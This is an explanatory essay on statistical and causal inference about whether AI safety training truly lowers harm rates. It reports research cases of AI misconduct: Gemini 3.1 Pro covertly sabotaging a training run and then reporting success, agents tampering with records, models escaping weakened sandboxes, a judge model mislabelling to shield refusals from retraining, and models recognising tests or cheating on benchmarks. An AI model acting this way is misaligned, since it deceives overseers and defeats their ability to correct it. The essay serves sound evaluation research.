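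For 0 harmful runs in 20, the upper limit on the harm rate is 3.84 / 23.84, or about 16%. For 0 in 500, it is about 0.8%. A limit below 0.1% requires roughly 3,840 runs with no harmful ones. These limits assume that the runs are independent. If the 500 runs are 20 repeats of 25 prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never does, there are only 25 independent observations and the limit is about 13%.

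Small samples weaken comparisons even more. Suppose an agent deleted a user's files in 2 of 20 runs before a mitigation and in none of 20 afterwards. If the mitigation did nothing and two of the 40 runs were going to go wrong anyway, both would be among the first 20 by chance about one time in four. Such a result is therefore very weak evidence of a fall, even if "we no longer observe this behaviour" is an accurate report of the test.

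### How a judge can produce a fall

A short formula shows how a judge's mistakes change the measured harm rate. Let r be the true harm rate. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. A share r of all answers is harmful, and the judge flags sensitivity × r. The remaining 1 − r is harmless, and the judge flags the false-positive rate × (1 − r). Adding the two gives:

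measured rate = sensitivity × r + false-positive rate × (1 − r)

If the judge has the same error rates on both releases, the measured change equals the true change multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate). With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, a true fall of 4 points would be measured as about 3.5. Such a judge understates a real fall, but on average it cannot produce a measured fall when the true rate is unchanged.

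A judge whose errors differ between releases can. In an invented case, the true harm rate is 10% in both releases and the false-positive rate is 2% in both. The judge catches 90% of the old model's harmful answers but only 60% of the new model's, which are subtler:

Old release: 0.90 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 10.8%

New release: 0.60 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 7.8%

The measured rate falls by 3 points with no change in harm. Safety training could well have this effect, since it changes how a model answers. If it removes blunt instructions but leaves partial help surrounded by warnings, the remaining harm is the kind that is hardest for the judge to detect.

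Chouldechova and colleagues, who give the same formula for attack success rates, show that measured rates for two systems may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time on each system and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge misses more successes on one system and raises more false alarms on the other. They also cite real cases. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake that was rare with other models. Other researchers found that measured success rates fall as the tested model writes longer answers, perhaps because judges' error rates vary with length.

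False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If 0.1% of answers are harmful and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, the measured rate is about 2.1%, and about 96% of the flagged answers are harmless. A mitigation that eliminated the harm would lower the measured rate only to 2.0%. Having people read every flagged answer removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge passed.

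### Correcting the count with human labels

The formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

r = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the old release, the corrected rate is (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2), and for the new one it is (7.8 − 2) / (60 − 2). Both come to 10%, so the fall disappears. The correction dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges.

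A developer has to estimate the judge's error rates by sampling answers from each release and asking people to label them, preferably without telling them which release produced each answer. The answers labelled harmful give the judge's sensitivity, and those labelled harmless give its false-positive rate. The sample must include answers that the judge passed. In 2,000 answers from the new release, the judge would leave 1,844 unflagged, 80 of them harmful, and a random sample of 200 unflagged answers would contain only about nine harmful ones. The developer may label a larger share of flagged answers than of unflagged ones, as long as it weights the results to correct for the difference.

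The confidence interval then has to reflect uncertainty about the judge as well as about the measured rate. Suppose the developer has 2,000 judged answers from each release and human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers from each. The corrected difference in the invented case is zero, plus or minus about 6 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Labelling 500 harmless answers per release instead of 100 narrows the margin to about 4 points, while labelling 500 harmful ones barely changes it, because at low harm rates the result is most sensitive to errors in the false-positive rate. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of around ten labels of each type and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two types.

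These corrections also assume that agreed human labels are true. If the labelling instructions omit the same subtle harms that the judge misses, the corrections will not account for them.

Measuring the judge's errors only on the old release and reusing them for the new one saves money, but it can make the correction wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the true rate changes, provided that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is really harmful. A new release may break this condition by changing the style of harmful answers as well as their number. In the invented case, applying the old error rates to the new release gives (7.8 − 2) / 88, or 6.6%. The resulting "corrected" fall of 3.4 points is also false, and is larger than the uncorrected one.

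Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why reusing one model's error rates for another can be worse than no correction. The correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by Youden's J, a measure of judge quality equal to sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so a weak judge magnifies the mismatch. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions. In biology, one of the judges had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers, hardly better than guessing, and 0.38 on Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models led to a confident estimate in the wrong direction. The exams tested knowledge, so these figures are little guide to the size of the problem for harm, but the arithmetic is the same. Fiedler advises evaluators to report J for each model, which requires labelled answers from each.

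### Causal Judge Evaluation

Many judges give a score instead of a verdict, and converting the score to a yes or no discards information. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrate the full score. A cheap judge scores every answer, and an expensive, trusted source labels a small sample. The method then fits a curve that predicts the trusted label from the cheap score and never falls as the score rises. The version they recommend also accounts for the answer's length, because judges often favour long answers. The evaluator applies the curve to every answer, averages the predictions, and adds the average error found in the labelled sample. The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that refits the curve on each resample.

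To test whether the curve carries over to another model, the evaluator collects about 50 to 200 trusted labels on that model's answers and averages the differences (label minus prediction). If the average is clearly different from zero, the curve is biased for the new model, and the evaluator should fit a new curve or decline to report an absolute level. Landesberg and Narayan stress that the curve can be biased even when the prompts are identical, since a new model may write in a style that the judge overrates.

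They tested the method on five model configurations, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. At this sample size, with trusted labels on 5% of answers, it ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all sample sizes and labelling rates, it averaged 94%. The raw scores also ranked fairly well, averaging 91%, but their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. Calibrated intervals with the bootstrap contained it about 95% of the time. The curve carried over to three other configurations but failed on one that the researchers had set up to be unhelpful, overstating its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

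The trusted labels came from GPT-5 and measured the quality of answers. The results therefore show that a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one, but not that it can stand in for human judgement of harm. The failure that the test caught was also enormous, and smaller ones are harder to detect. In the invented case with the subtler model, a curve fitted on the old release would put the new release at 7.5% instead of 10%. A check with 200 labels would detect that error only about one time in three, and detecting it four times in five would take nearly 700. Passing the test with a small sample is therefore weak support for a claimed fall of a few percentage points.

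A curve fitted on a more harmful old release would tend to overstate harm in a safer new one, hiding part of the improvement. Landesberg and Narayan found a similar bias when they tested their method on pairs of answers. Its intervals were about nine times narrower than those from Lee and colleagues' correction. But when 70% of the labelled sample and about 51% of the test data were positive, its estimate was 0.14 too high, while the older correction stayed close to the truth. Fitting the curve on labels from each release avoids this bias.

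### When the test changes between releases

Evaluation teams replace judges, add prompts and adjust settings for good reasons, but each change can alter the measured harm rate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is firm that scoring criteria, rubrics and graders should stay the same across versions and time points. It allows more flexibility in prompting, which depends on what evaluators want to learn.

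If the judge has changed, the developer should rescore all the old answers, which must have been kept. Suppose the old judge rated 12% of Release A's answers harmful, and an updated judge rated 5% of Release B's harmful. The developer runs the updated judge on A's stored answers and gets 8%. The change of judge therefore accounts for 4 points of the 7-point fall, and 3 remain to be explained. Rescoring does not make the judge equally accurate on both releases, so the human labels are still necessary. Rescoring a fixed set of labelled answers at every release will also show whether a judge supplied by another company has changed without notice.

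If the prompts or settings changed between tests, the developer cannot correct for the change with stored answers and has to run the old release again, with the new prompts and the same temperature, length limit and number of attempts. In a test of the whole release, each release should keep the system prompts and filters it shipped with. If the old release is no longer available, the developer can compare only the answers to prompts that both releases received under the same settings.

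Keeping the same prompts for years also has a drawback. The network warns that a model trained on a test's contents may do better on it than on unseen material, and a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. The network suggests keeping questions or answers private. A developer can also write new private prompts to the old specification and run both releases on them. If measured harm falls much more on the old prompts than on the new ones, familiarity with the test probably explains part of the fall.

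## Assumptions about time order, direction and mechanism

Suppose the fall from 12% to 5% is real, so that fresh prompts and careful human labels would confirm it. A developer that credits the safety training still assumes that the training took effect before the fall began, that the high harm rate that prompted the training does not distort the comparison, and that the training worked by making the model behave better. These are extra-statistical assumptions in Russo's scheme, so the developer needs evidence beyond the scores, such as its rollout logs, its reasons for acting when it did, and experiments that change the model or whether it recognizes a test.

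### When the fall began

A mitigation cannot have caused a fall that came before it. Suppose a developer announces an output filter on 1 June and credits it with a fall in the harm rate from 12% in April to 6% in late June. If the weekly rate was 10% in mid-May and 8% at the end of May, 4 of the 6 percentage points of the fall came before the announcement.

The filter could still have caused the fall, because it may have been running before anyone announced it. Suppose it halves harm wherever it runs, and the developer had switched it on for a third of conversations by mid-May and two-thirds by the end of the month. The overall rate would then have been 12 − 6 × 1/3, or 10%, and later 8%, which matches the weekly figures. To check this, the developer needs a record of how many conversations the filter covered each week. For safety training, it needs the share of users on each release, and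 ideally harm scores for copies of the model saved before and after training.

Time order can rule out an explanation for a published fall too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach. Most tasks could only be solved by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

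The last drop seems more likely to come from a change that reached both Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 than from something new in Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% on the same test, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated 22 September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A measure that Anthropic first used in Mythos 5.2 could explain the rate in that model, but not the low rate in Opus 5.5.

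### Harm as a cause of the mitigation

Developers usually add a mitigation because harm was high, so harm affects mitigation as well as mitigation affecting harm. Suppose a developer starts filtering questions about weapons, and the harm rate for those questions drops from 10% to 8%, while the rate for unfiltered questions about travel is 1%. Anyone who compares the two topics after the change will find more harm where the filter runs, and may conclude that the filter increases harm.

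Comparing the filtered topic before and after the filter tends instead to overstate the filter's effect. A developer that acts when a measured rate is high will sometimes be responding to a chance rise, and the next measurement will then probably be lower whatever the developer does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a developer tests 100 categories of harm on 200 prompts each, and the true harm rate is 5% in every category. The measured rates will still vary, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. The ten worst categories will average about 7.8%. The developer gives the model extra training on those ten, which has no effect, and tests them again on new prompts. They average about 5%, so harm appears to have fallen by 36%.

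The other 90 categories do not help as a comparison group. They averaged about 4.7% in the first test, because the developer had removed the ten highest results, and they also return to 5%. The trained categories fall by 2.8 points while the others rise by 0.3, so comparing the two groups makes the useless training appear to have caused a 3.1-point reduction.

In practice, some categories really are worse than others, and only part of the excess disappears on a retest. A rough formula for the expected result is:

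expected retest = overall average + reliability × (first result − overall average)

Reliability is the share of variance in measured rates that comes from true differences. If the true rates in this example had a standard deviation of 2 points, the true variance would be 4 and the chance variance about 2.4, giving a reliability of 4 / 6.4, or about 0.63. A category that first measured 10% would then measure about 8.1% on a retest with no mitigation.

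The easiest safeguard is to retest the chosen categories before changing anything and use the second result as the baseline. A developer with more categories than it can treat at once could also give the extra training to ten of the twenty worst, chosen at random. Chance would then have inflated the initial results of the trained and untrained groups equally on average.

### Scenarios kept because a model failed them

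Safety teams often build tests out of past failures. This is a sensible way to catch old problems, but it creates a severe form of the same error. Suppose a team runs 1,000 scenarios once each on Release A. The model has a 40% chance of doing harm in 100 of them and a 1% chance in the other 900. About 49 scenarios end in harm, and the team keeps those as its test. Release A's harm rate on this test is 100% by construction, but if the team ran the same model on it again, the rate would be about 33%.

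Rerunning Release A gives a fair baseline for chance, but keeping only the scenarios that A failed can still bias the comparison. Suppose Release A always fails 50 of the 1,000 scenarios, and Release B also always fails 50, 20 of which are the same. On the kept scenarios, A fails 100% every time and B fails 40%, although each fails 5% of the full 1,000. B looks safer only because the kept set includes all of A's failures and leaves out 30 of B's 50.

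Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit on their results in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They searched for serious failures in AI agents by writing simulated workplaces, running models in them with an automated auditor called Petri, and reading the transcripts. Once they had a compelling case, they ran a fixed version of the scenario 20 times on each model and used GPT-5.5 to classify the outcomes.

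In one scenario, an agent works for a fictional research team that plans to train away a model's internal representations of introspection, over the agent's objections. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. In one transcript, it replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the training run finished normally but changed nothing. It then reported success. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs.

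Those ten models had 0 harmful runs in 20, which gives an upper limit of about 16% on their rate of harm. That limit accounts only for chance variation between runs of this one scenario. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they warn that a low rate in another model may mean only that they did not find the version that would make it fail. In their view, 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but cannot rank models.

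Their fraud scenario shows how easily someone could misread such rates as progress. The agent helps a company founder who wants to hide a payment to himself. Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.7 in 3 and Opus 4.8 in 1. If the models were equally likely to tamper, a gap as wide as the one between 8 and 1 would arise only about one time in fifty, so it probably reflects some real difference in this scenario. But the older Opus 4.5 tampered in only 2 runs, so tampering did not decline steadily from version to version.

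In another scenario, about leaking confidential safety results, Opus 4.5 made no unauthorised disclosures in 20 runs. The same model had made them more often in earlier drafts of the scenario, where a human colleague was more active. Comparing results from an early draft with those from the final one would therefore show a fall in harm that came partly from rewriting the test. Lynch and colleagues propose fixed, shared scenarios that favour no developer's models. A developer comparing two releases could also search for failures equally hard in both.

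### Better conduct or a better score

Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic conceding that calling a model safer than its predecessor means that it "scored better on a set of evals someone built". A developer that credits a mitigation usually also means that the model now behaves better wherever people use it.

Russo contrasts two philosophers' views on whether a causal claim needs a mechanism. Daniel Little holds that one thing causes another only if a mechanism links them. Harold Kincaid denies that anyone must identify the mechanism to know that the causal relation exists. Kincaid's view is enough to support a claim about a model's harm score. If Release B scores 9% without the safety training and 5% with it, the training lowered the score, even if nobody knows how. But whether users encounter less harm depends on the mechanism, because some ways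 of lowering a score work only in tests.

The safety training may have used material close to the test. If so, the model may have learned little beyond how to respond to that type of prompt, a problem Anthropic has found in its own training.

Another possible explanation for a fall in measured harm is that the test items leaked. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that benchmark answers reach the public web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of code. It also reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. The security company Endor Labs confirmed that Claude Fable 5 cheated on 38 of 200 coding tasks, almost always by using fixes it had memorised in training. These were tests of ability, where a leak supplies the answer. A harm test rarely has an answer to copy, but a model may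 have read the scenario together with commentary on how a good agent would have behaved. Lynch and colleagues published their transcripts, and future models may well train on them.

The remaining possibility is evaluation awareness, meaning that the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it. This can happen even in an unfamiliar scenario, since an implausible email or an oddly convenient password may be enough for the model to detect the test.

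These explanations predict different results when the developer changes one thing and measures harm again:

| Explanation for the low score | Release B without the safety training | New private prompts of the same kind | Situations unlike the test | Same test with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better conduct | Harm rises | Harm stays low | Harm stays low | Harm stays low |
| Training close to the test | Harm rises | Harm stays low | Harm rises | Harm stays low |
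| Leaked test items | Harm stays low | Harm rises | Harm rises | Unclear, since recognising an item may also reveal the test |
| Training that raised awareness | Harm rises | Harm stays low if the prompts look like a test | Harm stays low if the situations look like a test | Harm rises |

Removing the safety training reveals leaked test items, because the leak lowers the score with or without the training. It does not reveal the other two rival explanations, in which the training does lower the score. New prompts can fail to detect the model's awareness of being tested, because the model may recognise them as tests too.

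A mitigation can also change the score by influencing the judge. Lynch and colleagues gave language models transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction, and asked whether that model had complied. When told that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. On the same transcripts, it gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls when the stated consequence was reversed and 27.8% when no consequence was stated. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to endorse, and the four models they tested from other companies gave the wrong label in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls under the first prompt. Still, a developer that starts training on its judge's verdicts, and tells the judge so, could change the measured harm rate without changing the model under test.

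### Where awareness sits in the causal paths

If safety training makes a model more likely to recognise tests, awareness is a mediator, a step on the path from the mitigation to the outcome:

safety training → better conduct → lower measured harm

safety training → evaluation awareness → lower measured harm

Both paths can produce the same score. Suppose Release B does harm in 1% of the test runs in which it recognises the test. Without the training, it recognises the test in 20% of runs and does harm in 11% of the runs in which it doesn't, so its measured harm rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 11% = 9%.

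The training might lead the model to recognize 60% of test runs as tests and leave harm in the other runs at 11%. The measured rate is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11, or 5%. Or it might leave recognition at 20% and lower harm in the other runs to 6%, which also gives 5% (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6). The developer would announce the same result in both cases. In ordinary use, however, assuming the model never suspects a test, harm stays at 11% in the first case and falls from 11% to 6% in the second.

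A confounder is a common cause of the mitigation's use and of the harm rate. A model's awareness that it is being tested is a confounder only if it affects whether the mitigation is used. For example, a monitoring system might add a safety reminder only in runs where the model remarks that it is being tested. Awareness would then trigger the reminder and also lower harm directly, and the reminder would be credited with the effect of awareness as well as its own.

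A more common case lies between these. Suppose Release B has a more capable base model (the model before safety training), which recognises tests more easily, and the developer ships it together with the new training:

decision to ship Release B → safety training → lower measured harm

decision to ship Release B → new base model → evaluation awareness → lower measured harm

The common cause is the decision to ship both changes at once, and the base model affects the score partly through awareness. Adjusting for awareness would remove that part of the bias. But if the training raises awareness, the same adjustment would remove part of the training's effect on the score. The developer therefore has to know why awareness rose before deciding whether to adjust for it.

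Comparing only the runs in which the model did not say it suspected a test can create a new bias. Models notice the most artificial scenarios first. If the training raises awareness, the trained version's remaining runs come mostly from realistic scenarios, while the untrained version's include more artificial ones, and the two sets may differ in how strongly they elicit harm. Some models also recognise a test without saying so, and the comparison would still include those runs.

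The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro show how little a small split of this kind can establish. In the research-team scenario, the model voiced suspicion of a test in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs (58%) and in 4 of the other 8 (50%). Combining the two groups' Wilson limits gives an interval for the difference of about −30 to +45 percentage points, so awareness might have made sabotage much more common, much less common, or neither. To detect a true difference of 8 points four times out of five, the researchers would need about 560 runs with voiced suspicion and 560 without.

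More runs would not show whether the suspicion led to the sabotage or the other way round. A model planning to deceive its operators may reason longer about its situation and so be more likely to mention a test, in which case the sabotage would explain the suspicion. Lynch and colleagues call the split weak evidence either way, but they find it striking that the model that sabotaged covertly most often also suspected a test most often. Awareness of a test could also make a model's score worse than its real conduct, because a model might behave worse in a scenario it takes for fiction.

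### Experiments that change awareness

Researchers can avoid these problems by changing awareness themselves and measuring harm again. They usually do this with activation steering, which strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. To explain a fall in harm between two releases, they need to steer both. If awareness explained the whole fall in the invented example, fully suppressing it would give 11% both with and without the training. If conduct had improved, the result would be 6% with the training and 11% without it. Steering only the newer release would show whether it behaves differently in tests, but not how much of the fall came from that difference.

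Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested the method on a model whose deployment behaviour they already knew. They had trained it to write type hints (notes in Python code stating what kind of data a variable holds) more often in evaluations than in deployment. Steering made the model behave in evaluations as it would in deployment, even though they built the steering pattern from the model as it was before this training. This result is encouraging, but writing type hints is a much simpler habit than hiding misconduct, so it does not show whether steering works as well for harm.

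In developers' own tests, suppressing awareness has sometimes raised measured harm. Lynch and colleagues report that it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7% in an older test scenario. In Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful system prompts and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). According to a passage quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*, a moderate increase came from one steering pattern, which contrasted testing with conversation.

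Anthropic offered two explanations for the Opus 4.6 result. The first is that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest. The second is that the model may detect misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test. It would then do the same with real users, and suppressing the habit would make it look worse than it is. thezvi notes that the steering reduced how often the model voiced awareness of being tested but had little effect on unvoiced awareness. If so, the experiment removed only part of the awareness and may have understated how much it affects the model's behavior.

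Anthropic said it withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model recognised the tests so often that the company did not trust them to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested and reasoning about grading had "only modest behavioral effects". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that the card underestimates this awareness.

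The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives a detailed count of evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The judge gave a high score to 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

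That gap matters for the fall in sandbox misuse from 21% to 3.1%. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same share of high awareness scores but misused the sandbox in 3.3% and 21% of scenarios respectively, which is some evidence that awareness is not the whole explanation. The awareness scores come from different transcripts, however, so the models' awareness may have differed more in the sandbox itself. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) gives misuse rates of 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and no more than 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 in a similar Anthropic test. This does not resolve the question, because that test also used weakened sandboxes, which a model might recognise in the same way.

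*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which comes from outside the company, gives the clearest comparison of two recent releases. Each model was given a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line lowered cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1. The improvement from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it.

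peralice did this work in a couple of days, chose the wording because it had seemed most telling in earlier tests, and calls the results tentative. The line may also have discouraged cheating as an implied instruction, whether or not it changed what the model inferred about being tested. But some improvement remained without it, so the announcement of a test cannot explain the whole fall on this task. On a separate coding task with an accidental flaw in its scoring, Fable 5.2 did cheat, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

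## No confounding: what else changed between releases

Even if harm really fell after safety training began, the training may have contributed little, because a new release rarely changes only one thing. *Causal Software Engineering* (Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) gives an imagined example from ordinary software. A team changes how its program retries failed requests. Delays drop within an hour, and the monitoring dashboard shows the change as the cause. In that hour, however, another service also gained capacity and some traffic moved away from an overloaded region, and either could have shortened the delays. When the team later repeats the rollout without the extra capacity, the delays return and an incident follows.

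A developer that credits safety training with the fall from 12% to 5% can make the same mistake. To rule it out, the developer has to justify the assumption of no confounding, which is usually the hardest part of the claim to defend.

### What the assumption requires

Bulbulia, in *Methods in Causal Inference Part 1*, gives the standard formal version of no confounding, or exchangeability. With T for the treatment and L for the measured background variables, it reads:

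Y(0), Y(1) ⫫ T | L

The symbol ⫫ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Let each unit be a conversation, T be whether the model had the new training, and L be the topic. The formula means that, among conversations on the same topic, T carries no information about how likely harm would have been with or without the training.

The assumption concerns potential outcomes, so the two groups' observed harm rates may differ, and they will if the training works. To estimate the effect on Release B's own conversations, the developer needs only the half about Y(0):

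E[Y(0) | T = 1, L] = E[Y(0) | T = 0, L]

For each topic, the developer is assuming that an untrained B would have behaved just like A.

Random assignment makes the equation true on average because it is unrelated to topics, filters or anything else that affects harm. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, describes no confounding without potential outcomes, by comparing what happens when people only observe a system with what happens when they intervene in it. His approach suggests that the developer ask whether randomly choosing which conversations got the training would have produced the same harm rates as the two releases. If B also has a stricter filter, the answer is probably no.

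### Finding the back-door paths

The developer should first list every difference between the releases, including those it thinks unimportant. Pietrantuono and colleagues propose an "intervention log" for software, which records what changed, when and where, what else changed, and which outcomes the change is expected to affect. In their sample entry, a new retry policy is applied to 10% of the traffic in one region. During the same period, a connected service grows from 20 copies to 40 and 12% of traffic moves elsewhere. Keeping such a log during a launch is much easier than reconstructing it six months later.

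The next step is to draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Suppose again that a scandal over Release A prompted both the safety training and a stricter output filter. The new base model was also more capable, which worried the developer enough to add more training. And in launch week a contract with schools brought in many students, who rarely ask risky questions. The arrows are:

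scandal → safety training

scandal → output filter → harm rate

capability → safety training

capability → harm rate

school contract → mix of conversations → harm rate

A back-door path connects the mitigation to the outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the mitigation. There are two here:

safety training ← scandal → output filter → harm rate

safety training ← capability → harm rate

Each path contains a common cause, so training and low harm would be correlated even if the training did nothing. Adjusting for a variable on such a path blocks it. The developer could block the first path by comparing conversations under the same filter, if some took place with the training and others without it. If two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked, and adjusting for that variable opens it.

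The back-door criterion, which Bulbulia takes from Judea Pearl, requires the adjustment variables to block every back-door path and to be unaffected by the mitigation. For example, if the new training drives away people who want dangerous instructions, it changes the mix of conversations, and holding that mix fixed would remove part of the training's effect on live harm.

Drawing the graph does not prove that its arrows are right. Bulbulia points out that leaving out an arrow is as much an assertion as drawing one, and advises researchers who disagree about the graph to publish several and report an analysis for each. If the safety team thinks capability lowers harm and the product team thinks it has no effect, the developer should report how much of the fall in harm it would credit to the training under each view.

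### Coincidences and common causes

The school contract is a different kind of problem, because nothing in the graph links it to the safety training. The two merely happened in the same week. But the contract still biases the comparison of A with B, because every conversation after the launch had both the training and the new mix of users. Seen from the level of single conversations, the launch date is a common cause:

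safety training ← launch date → mix of conversations → harm rate

Comparing many releases helps when other changes coincide with the training by chance, but not when a lasting common cause prompts both. Suppose a stricter filter lowers harm by 3 percentage points. If the developer decides about filters and training separately, the filter will be about as common in releases with the training as in those without. The estimate from any one pair of releases may be off by 3 points in either direction, but the errors tend to cancel over many pairs. If scandals always prompt both measures, the filter arrives with the training every time, and the developer will overestimate the training's effect by 3 points however many releases it compares.

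With only two releases, the errors cannot cancel out, so the developer has to account for the filter even if it decided on each measure separately.

### The usual candidates

Most differences between two releases fall into a few categories. The developer can remove some of these differences with little effort by sending both models the same prompts in the same week.

| What changed | How it could change harm by itself | Does a test with the same prompts remove it? |
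|---|---|---|
| Base model | A more capable model may recognise dangerous requests better, or answer them more usefully | No |
| Pretraining data | A model that never read a recipe for a poison is less able to repeat it | No |
| Other post-training | Training for helpfulness or coding may change how often the model refuses | No |
| System prompt | New instructions may put whole topics off limits | Only if both models get the same system prompt |
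| Filters | A filter may block harmful answers that the model still writes | Only if both models have the same filters or none |
| Tools | An agent that cannot send email cannot send a harmful one | Only if both models have the same tools |
| Product rules | Age checks, bans and usage limits keep some people out | Yes |
| User mix | A new group of customers may ask fewer risky questions | Yes |
| Calendar time | Attackers learn new methods, and news events prompt new requests | Mostly, but a later model may have seen more material about the test |

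Changes to the base model, the pretraining data and the other post-training all become part of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so nobody can switch them off afterwards. They are also the hardest changes to notice from outside. A customer may notice a new age check, but only the developer knows that the last round of coding examples included 5,000 in which the model declined to write malware.

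Developers can easily swap system prompts and filters between releases for a test, but the resulting configuration may never have had users. Release B's training may work better with the system prompt written for it. If B gives harmful answers 5% of the time with its own system prompt and 7% with A's, both figures are correct, and the developer should report the one that matches its claim.

A test with fixed prompts also removes differences between users, because it involves no users. Such a test suits claims about how the model answers those prompts, but anyone explaining a fall in harm in live conversations still has to account for the mix of users.

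### Holding the mix of conversations fixed

Suppose, in a new invented example, that a model gives harmful answers in 8% of high-risk conversations and 0.5% of all others. High-risk conversations make up 20% of the total in spring and 10% in autumn. The overall harm rates are:

Spring: 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.0%

Autumn: 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1.25%

Harm has fallen by more than a third, although the model has not changed. A mitigation that the developer introduced in the summer would get credit for this fall, which was caused by a change in who was using the product.

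The remedy is standardisation, which applies the like-for-like formula from Wang and colleagues with weights from a single chosen population. With the autumn mix as the weights, this example gives (8 − 8) × 0.1 + (0.5 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.

Now suppose the harm rate in high-risk conversations also fell in autumn, from 8% to 5%, while the rate in other conversations stayed at 0.5%. The overall autumn rate is then 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.95%, so the raw fall from spring is 1.05 points. With the autumn mix held fixed, harm fell from 1.25% to 0.95%, or 0.3 points. With the spring mix held fixed, it fell from 2.0% to 1.4%, or 0.6 points. Both answers are valid, and which one to use depends on the population in the estimand. The autumn mix suits a claim about harm prevented since the mitigation launched, while the spring mix shows what the mitigation would have done for the earlier users.

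A change in the mix of conversations can also hide progress. If the high-risk share had doubled from 10% to 20% while the harm rate in each kind of conversation fell by a quarter, the overall rate would have risen from 1.25% to 1.5%.

The categories have to be narrow enough that shifts in the mix of conversations within them don't distort their harm rates. Suppose "high-risk" covers weapons questions, with a harm rate of 14%, and drug questions, with a rate of 2%. In spring, each makes up half of the category, which gives 8%. If weapons questions drop to a quarter of the category by autumn, the category's harm rate falls to 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 2, or 5%. This shift accounts for the whole improvement in the previous example, again with no change in the model. The developer also needs to sort both seasons' conversations with the same classifier. If an updated classifier labels more harmless conversations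 as high-risk, the harm rate in that category will fall even if the model hasn't changed.

### Capability

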